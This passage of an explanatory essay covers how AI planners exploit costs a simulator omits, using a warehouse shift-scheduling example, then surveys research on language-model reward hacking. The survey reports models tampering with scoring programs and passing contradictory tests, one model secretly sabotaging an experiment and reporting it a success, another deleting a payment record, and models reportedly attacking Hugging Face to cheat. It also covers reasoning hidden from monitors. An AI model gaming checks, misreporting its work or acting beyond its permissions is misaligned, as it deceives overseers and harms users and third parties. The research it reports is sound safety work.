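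If national law classes the picking as heavy work, a 12-hour night shift is illegal. Suppose the planner nevertheless adds the law back to the model as a cost, and estimates that inspectors would catch the company in one year out of ten and fine it €500,000. The expected fine is €50,000 a year and the gain is €210,000, so breaking the law still comes out ahead. A higher fine might change that, but a busier warehouse would then raise the gain and make breaking the law profitable again.

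A better method is to remove the illegal plans first and compare only the rest. Here, that rules out every two-shift schedule. The night shift can last at most eight hours, and the rest rule limits any other shift to 13, so two shifts can cover only 21 hours of the day. Every legal schedule therefore needs a third shift, and the third changeover cancels the entire gain.

When the U.S. workplace safety regulator limited cotton dust, which damages textile workers' lungs, the industry argued that the regulator should first have weighed the costs against the benefits. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the law did not require this, because Congress had already decided how much weight workers' health should have. The regulator had to protect it as far as was feasible, meaning "capable of being done". The ruling concerned regulators rather than companies' own plans, but a planner that puts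 a price on a legal duty makes a similar mistake, because it reopens a decision that the legislature has already made.

A duty based on a right can differ from other duties because the person who holds the right can sometimes waive it. If a contract promises a worker free Sundays, the company can ask the worker to swap one for another day. An AI that values the Sunday at €80 and adds this to the plan's costs hasn't asked for the worker's agreement. Likewise, counting the workers' losses in the table is better than ignoring them, but it doesn't show that the workers accept the risk.

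An AI should also be careful about deciding legal questions by itself. The directive lets each country define heavy work and allows exceptions, such as for dock workers or foreseeable surges in demand, usually in return for equivalent rest at another time. The planner can identify the rule and the relevant facts, then refer the question to someone responsible for answering it. If that person finds that the picking doesn't count as heavy work and that the rota keeps the night crew's average hours within the general limits, the plan remains an option.

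### A second model

An independently built model may include what the first one lacks. In *Integrating human factors into discrete event simulation*, Dode, Greig and colleagues (2016) worked on a production model that included fatigue, recovery and learning, and set out to check its fatigue predictions against operators' reports. If a model like this also favoured the 12-hour schedule, the planner would have better evidence for that schedule. Running a copy of the first simulator with different random numbers would add no such evidence, and neither would an uncertainty penalty if all the models it compared lacked fatigue.

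DARPA has built a recheck of this kind into the Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency (SCEPTER), a programme for machine-made battle plans. According to DARPA's official description, *SCEPTER*, the software searches simplified models at 10,000 to 100,000 times the speed of real events, with up to 10,000 simulated agents. A few of the best plans then go through detailed simulators that the military already trusts, and through human review.

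One contractor, BAE Systems, derives its simplified models from runs of the detailed ones. Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame ‘strategic chaos’ with AI* (2023) reports that human experts have to judge which details the simplified version can drop. The recheck can catch a mistake in that judgement but not something the detailed simulator also leaves out, which is why the human review matters. The programme's manager said in 2023 that it was still at the "can this possibly work?" stage, so it is an example of a sensible design but not yet of a successful one.

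Rechecking only the best few plans can also leave planners with no usable plan. Suppose that a search scores 10,000 plans whose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and that the fast model scores 100 of them three standard deviations too high because of something it omits. On average, about 99 per cent of the ten highest-scoring plans would be ones that exploit the omission. The detailed simulator might correctly reject all ten, and the planners would then have to correct the fast model and search again, or recheck a much wider sample.

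### A trial that measures the missing quantity

A real trial can reveal what every available model omits. The Pentagon's testing manual describes a loop of "predict, live test, refine", in which testers use live results to measure a model's uncertainty and improve it. It matters that the prediction comes first, because people can explain almost any result once they have seen it.

In the warehouse, the company could move six of the 30 picking positions to 12-hour shifts for four weeks, using volunteers who can return to their old shifts at any time. It should measure what the simulator left out, such as picking speed, errors and near misses in the last four hours of each shift. Profit alone would be a poor measure because a plan can stay profitable while harming others, as with spoofing.

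Injuries are too rare for a trial of this size to compare their rates. At the rates assumed above, the six positions would have about 0.16 injuries in four weeks on the old schedule and 0.20 on the new one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a ratio of 1.24, the trial would need about 300 injuries on the old schedule and more on the new, or roughly thirty years of each. Even *Characteristics of working hours and the risk of occupational injuries*, a study of 18,700 Finnish hospital employees, could only place the increase in the odds of injury on long shifts between 6 and 42 per cent. The trial therefore has to measure more common signs of fatigue, and the planner has to rely on published research for the injury risk.

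Suppose it shows a slowdown of 4 per cent, where the simulator predicted none. The slowdown costs €134,400 a year, which leaves €75,600 of the gain and lowers the company's break-even ratio for injuries from 1.42 to 1.15. At the best estimate of 1.24, the 12-hour schedule now loses the company €44,400 a year, not counting the workers' losses.

Four weeks may be too short for exhaustion to build up, and volunteers may cope better than their colleagues. An injury also cannot be undone, so the planner needs some evidence that the risk is small before it proposes the trial. No trial is acceptable for plans such as the nuclear strikes in the crisis games.

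### "Every model omits something"

This objection is correct, and NASA's standard concedes that no model is "a perfect replica" of the system it represents. If any omission were enough to reject a plan, nobody could plan with a simulator. But most omissions don't affect the choice. If plan A scores higher than plan B, the omitted costs $c_A$ and $c_B$ change the ranking only when

$$c_A - c_B > S_A - S_B,$$

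where $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the scores. The warehouse simulator may also leave out heating, but both schedules heat the building for 24 hours a day. Fatigue matters because it affects one schedule much more than the other. The planner can also match its effort to the stakes, as the Pentagon's rule allows, and spend little time on a plan that is cheap to undo.

The objection is harder to answer for omissions that nobody has thought to list. One possible defence is to search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a *quantilizer*, which ranks plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The plans come from a trusted *base distribution*, such as the plans a human manager might make, weighted by how likely the manager is to choose each one.

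The method limits the harm from an omission without anyone having to identify it. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ in the base distribution and $q$ the fraction at the top. A quantilizer picks plan $a$ with a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$. If the plan has an omitted cost $c(a) \ge 0$, the quantilizer's average omitted cost is therefore at most

$$\sum_a \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\gamma}[c].$$

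Drawing from the top tenth can multiply the average omitted cost by at most 10, and drawing from the top hundredth by at most 100. In the search of 10,000 plans with 100 exploits, if the base distribution makes every plan equally likely, the results are:

| The planner picks at random from | Chance of picking an exploit |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 plans | 1% |
| The best 1,000 | 9.5% |
| The best 100 | 63% |
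| The best 10 | 99% |

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If managers already put people on 12-hour shifts half the time, the quantilizer will treat those shifts as normal, and the workers' fatigue will go unnoticed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that choosing $q$ is also risky, because a smaller fraction seems to improve performance while the danger grows, until the plan may suddenly fail. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A planner that drew a new plan each day from the best 1,000 would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one exploit in a month.

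Quantilizers also give up most of the benefit of an exceptional plan. They make sense where a bad surprise would do serious harm and ordinary plans are good enough. They are less useful for a warehouse that can try a new schedule for four weeks and change back.

### "Good plans often look strange"

A planner should check a strange plan before deciding whether to reject it. If it rejected everything unfamiliar, it would be useless, and it could discard its own best idea. People may have dismissed a real warning in the same way when they called Van Riper's strike an artefact.

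Suppose the warehouse simulator recommends something that looks like a bug, such as storing phone chargers next to cat litter. The planner traces the gain and finds that many customers order both, so pickers walk less when the two are close together. Order records and a tape measure can confirm this. Adding fatigue to the simulator increases the plan's advantage, because people who walk less get less tired. The 12-hour schedule looks far more ordinary, and many real workplaces use one, but its advantage depends on workers never getting tired.

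### Proceeding, reporting or declining

What the planner should do depends on what the checks find:

| Finding | What the planner should do |
|---|---|
| The plan wins over the whole plausible range and respects everyone's rights | Proceed within its authority, and state the assumptions |
| The plan wins over only part of the range, and a safe trial could settle the question | Propose the trial and leave the decision to the people responsible |
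| The plan breaks a legal duty, or harms people whose agreement it needs and lacks | Decline it and explain why |
| The plan loses over most of the range | Decline it and report the gap in the simulator |
| Nobody can estimate the missing cost, and the damage could be permanent | Decline to act on the plan and refer it to the people responsible |

A planner who goes ahead with a plan can also commit to checking it along the way. In another of Lempert and colleagues' cases, a Californian water agency tested its long-term plan under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, costs and its own performance. The plan missed its cost target in about 120 of them. The analysts then kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and correct any large shortfall. With that change, the plan missed the target in about 30.

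When the planner refers a plan to someone else, it should state both the size of the gain and what the gain depends on. A manager who reads only that 12-hour shifts are worth €210,000 a year will probably adopt them. The planner should add that the simulator leaves out fatigue, that work slowed by 4 per cent in the trial, and that with that slowdown the schedule loses money unless long shifts raise injuries by less than 15 per cent. One aim of NASA's standard is to make improper uses of a model apparent to decision makers, who may never see the model.

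A planner that declines a plan should still report it. If the planner drops the 12-hour schedule without comment and submits the next-best one, nobody learns that the simulator omits fatigue, and the next search will find the same schedule or one with 11-hour shifts. The planner should keep the schedule off the list of options and send it to the simulator's developers, labelled as an example of a suspected flaw. NASA requires a record of each known defect until somebody resolves it, and recommends giving users a way to report unusual results. After the developers add fatigue, the planner should search again and repeat the checks, because a correction can open new gaps, as the revised Traveller rules did.

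## Whether language models recognise and decline exploits

A planner needs two abilities to follow these steps. *Recognition* is seeing that a strategy defeats the purpose of the task, and *restraint* is then choosing not to use it. EURISKO lacked recognition because it had no information about navies beyond the rulebook. Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing in a simulated shop could be illegal, but later proposed it anyway.

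The rate at which a model uses exploits doesn't show whether it fails to recognise them or fails to decline them. Suppose two models each use an exploit in 60 per cent of tasks. One recognises the exploit in only 40 per cent of tasks and always declines it when it does. The other recognises it every time and usually uses it anyway. A clearer explanation of the task might help the first model, but the second already recognises the exploit without one.

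Most of the evidence comes from programming, where automated tests check a model's code. A set of tests is a little like a simulator, because it tries a program on only a few of the inputs that real users would supply. A program that returns memorised answers to the test inputs will pass but fail when users supply other inputs, so it is a self-defeating omission exploit. Tampering with the scoring program is a different fault, since it would raise the score even if the tests covered every possible input. Researchers usually count both as *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way its designers did not intend, so their figures are only a rough guide to how models treat costs that a simulator leaves out.

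### Models that know the user would object

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 sometimes gamed programming tasks by altering the scoring program or returning an answer the scorer had already computed. It did this in 0.7 per cent of runs on one broad set of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on a set of AI research tasks, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program there.

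METR asked o3 whether one of these plans adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were what the user wanted. So o3 could recognise at least some exploits when asked. Its answers don't prove that it had thought about the user's intention before acting, because the question drew its attention to that intention.

METR also tried adding a warning or an explanation to one task. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results, which come from 20 runs with each wording:

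| Addition to the task | Runs in which o3 planned an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

With 20 runs, a result of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate from about 58 to 92 per cent, so the differences between the wordings could be due to chance. But none of the wordings came close to stopping the behaviour. METR knows of only one case in which a person attempting its tasks did anything similar, even though people could earn more money by scoring higher. However, people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

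METR concedes that o3 may have realised that the Alzheimer's story was made up, or treated the tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions were welcome. The same doubt applies to the simulated shops.

### Tasks that an honest program cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating without the need to judge each program by hand. It uses existing programming tasks, with the tests changed to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test required a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implied 2. In the other, two tests required different results from the same input. Models were told to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, so they could pass only by violating the specification.

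On realistic software projects, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the tasks with one wrong value and 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9 per cent. A pass doesn't prove that the model knew it was cheating, since it could have mistaken the odd test for an exception missing from the description.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more here than in METR's experiment. On short problems with contradictory tests, the loosest instruction was to follow the description and pass all the tests, while the strictest was to look for flawed tests, stop and explain them. GPT-5 cheated in 92 per cent of tasks with the least effective wording and 1 per cent with the strictest. For o3, the strictest wording reduced the rate from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. One likely reason is that the strictest wording gave the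 model something else to do when it got stuck, whereas "do not cheat" only ruled out an option.

Zhong and colleagues tested this idea more directly by letting models end a task and flag it for a person. On the realistic projects with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, while Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. GPT-5's drop suggests that it could often tell something was wrong and cheated because it had no acceptable way to stop. But the new instruction also mentioned that a task might contain errors, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the problem more often.

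Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. This approach can't work for a planner, which has to use the simulator to compare plans. It is more practical to let the planner report a suspect plan without having to submit a winning one.

### Cheating by newer models

The published ImpossibleBench rates are for 2025 models, but other tests show that their successors still cheat. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of runs on an early version of one METR test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's main set of software tasks than any other public model METR had tested on them. These results can't be compared with ImpossibleBench's, because the tasks differ and most of METR's have honest solutions. Findings differ on whether more capable models cheat more.

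Whether a model has exploited a test can depend on what the test is meant to represent, as another of Rogero's examples shows. The coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software faults. The auditor judged that 63 per cent of the successful fixes came from finding a known solution instead of working one out. A professional programmer would be right to use a published fix, so using one defeats the test only if the task is meant to represent a fault that nobody has fixed yet.

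A cheating model can also harm people outside the test. According to Rogero, in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. They also attacked several other victims.

### Restraint without secrecy

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, tried to distinguish models that miss a harm from models that notice it and proceed. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a founder who was closing his company. It sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved. It then read the lawyer's instruction to wait and a record of a $35,000 payment to the founder, and still removed that record when the founder asked. In another run of the scenario, it recognised that the figure was misleading and refused to send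 it. So the model could recognise the problem, but either didn't do so reliably or didn't always act on it.

A model can also recognise a problem and respond badly. In a different simulation, a research team ordered an experiment that the model objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in one case it made sure the experiment would have no effect, then reported it as a success. Eleven other models did something similar in only one of 220 runs in total, although several openly blocked or changed the experiment without permission. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour, partly by testing Gemini, so these figures aren't a fair ranking of the models.

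A planner that secretly altered a company's schedule to protect workers would create the same problem, because the managers would wrongly believe they had tested the long shifts. If the planner declined openly, the managers could explain anything it had misunderstood.

### A test for missing costs

In all these tests, the model could find the conflict in its instructions or files. An omission is harder to notice because nothing in the simulator refers to it. In *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, for example, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how a language model that uses online tools may learn to choose the most accurate one and ignore delays and fees, because its training environment didn't penalise either. They call this a reward gap and propose testing agents with redundant tools, some of which are slow or have hidden fees.

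The warehouse example would make a harder test. Researchers could give a model the simulator that leaves out fatigue, tell it that a company will use the schedule it produces, and record whether its report mentions fatigue and whether it recommends 12-hour shifts without a trial. A model that mentioned fatigue but still recommended the shifts without a trial would have recognised the exploit but not declined it. The test would also need a version in which the simulator includes fatigue and long shifts still perform best. Otherwise, a model could score well by rejecting every unusual schedule.

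### How learning to cheat can spread

Training can weaken restraint as well as strengthen it. If cheating earns a model more reward, reinforcement learning makes it cheat more often. To study what else such a model learns, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on programming tasks with loopholes and gave them hints about how to exploit these. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results, published in November 2025, and says the models also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. Rogero adds that later training on human feedback removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

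The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that the shortcut was permitted, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still learned to exploit the loopholes, but it mostly did not develop the other misconduct.

The usual explanation is that a model already associates cheating with other bad behaviour. When it learns to cheat against the developer's wishes, it becomes more like a character who would do so. When it has permission, cheating is just following instructions, so there is less reason for the model's character to change. This explanation is plausible, but Rogero notes that researchers still understand the effect poorly.

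Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with an open model, Llama 3.3, and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. Those given permission to cheat scored about as well on tests of broader misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. But Golechha and colleagues reported no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested, so its effect may depend on the model or on details of the training.

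Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission beforehand, by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored higher for misconduct (0.37 to 0.55 across training runs) than cheating models that had not been trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36). A model's stated opinion about exploits therefore does not reliably predict how later training will affect it.

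### Permission and intended realism

Inoculation prompting is in tension with teaching a model to respect intended realism. Developers permit exploits by telling the model that passing the tests is all that matters in this environment. A planner often has to assume, without being told, that other things matter too. For example, a company that asks for a warehouse schedule wants one that works with real people, even if its simulator doesn't model fatigue.

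The two lessons are compatible if the model learns that exploits are acceptable only with explicit permission. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), for example, two small models trained on arithmetic puzzles used a loophole nearly every time they read a note about it, but almost never after the researchers removed the note.

A more capable model might draw a broader lesson, for example that exploits are allowed in anything resembling a test. Developers could check by giving a trained model the same simulator with three different introductions. One would permit exploits, another would explain that a real business will use the result, and the third would give no purpose. The third matters most, because users seldom list everything that a simulator is supposed to represent. If the model used exploits as often with the third introduction as with the first, the remedy would have prevented one kind of misconduct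 while encouraging another.

Repairing the environment avoids this tension, though developers can repair only the gaps they know about. METR recommends fixing detected loopholes in the scoring program, because punishing the model for detected cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, models trained on a repaired version of the problems didn't develop the broader misconduct.

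### Teaching reasons for restraint

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to make restraint carry over to unfamiliar situations. Their tests placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They trained versions of the model on different material and measured how often each one misbehaved. Material is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words:

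| Additional training material | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

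The examples in the second row always showed the right action but helped only a little. The model learned much more when the examples also gave good reasons. In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. These examples differed most from the tests, yet they were the most efficient material. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution.

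The model trained on advice also did best in a separate, broader audit. Training directly on cases like the tests lowered the test score but did not improve results elsewhere as much. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

The advice concerned users who could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, much like a manager with a profitable plan that harms others. But the wrongdoing in such a dilemma is usually clear from the description. Learning to refuse blackmail might make a planner more willing to give up a harmful schedule without making it better at noticing that the simulator leaves out fatigue. Kutasov and colleagues also say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

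Developers also can't assume that restraint learned from ethical advice will carry over to factory schedules or tax rates, so they would have to test it there. Anthropic trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that it almost never resorted to blackmail, but misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models partly to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

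Recognition is also becoming harder to measure. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A model might therefore notice that a simulator leaves out a cost and proceed anyway, without mentioning it in the text that researchers read. His team is developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity instead.

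### What developers ask for

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal. It also asks for "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're being tested or observed", a passage that Lynch and colleagues quote. Under this guidance, a model running a shop should pay refunds and stay out of cartels even if it suspects that the customers are simulated.

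The constitution's advice about unreal situations is less useful when everybody knows that the situation is unreal. A planner that tries out 12-hour shifts in a simulator isn't mistaken about whether the simulated workers can be injured. The danger comes when somebody uses the schedule in a real warehouse. The planner shouldn't always avoid exploits inside the simulator, since finding them can help the developers correct it. But it must not present a plan that relies on an exploit as ready for use. That requirement follows more from the constitution's general demand for honesty than from its advice about unreal situations.

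OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, starts from what people are trying to achieve. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models to show "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address", without departing from what people intend or escaping their oversight. This guidance applies well to self-defeating exploits. A manager who asks for the highest-scoring schedule almost certainly wants one that would also work best in the warehouse, so a faithful planner would point out that the simulator doesn't model fatigue.

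Human intent is a weaker guide to cost-shifting exploits, because the person giving the instructions may want what the exploit delivers. A trader, for example, might be happy with profits from spoofing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that the Model Spec's value of minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that its value of care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A model that followed these values would have reason to refuse to spoof, even if the trader wanted it to.

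Neither document settles a case like the legal version of the warehouse schedule, where, on the best estimate of the injury risk, long shifts benefit the company but harm the workers more than the company gains. A planner can be honest about this, faithful to the manager and attentive to the workers, and still not know whether to recommend the schedule. The answer depends on how much the workers' losses should count and who is entitled to decide. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, writing that many of the Spec's new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases because their answers are overdetermined, with several considerations all pointing the same way.

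Both documents also leave open how a model should work out how realistic a simulator is meant to be when nobody has said. If the company is available, the planner can ask whether the schedule has to account for fatigue. EURISKO's situation was harder, because Lenat wanted to win the tournament but some of the other players thought a fleet should be able to travel home. A model following Lenat's intent would have entered the fleet that could not travel home, while one that gave more weight to the other players' expectations might have asked the organisers for a ruling first.
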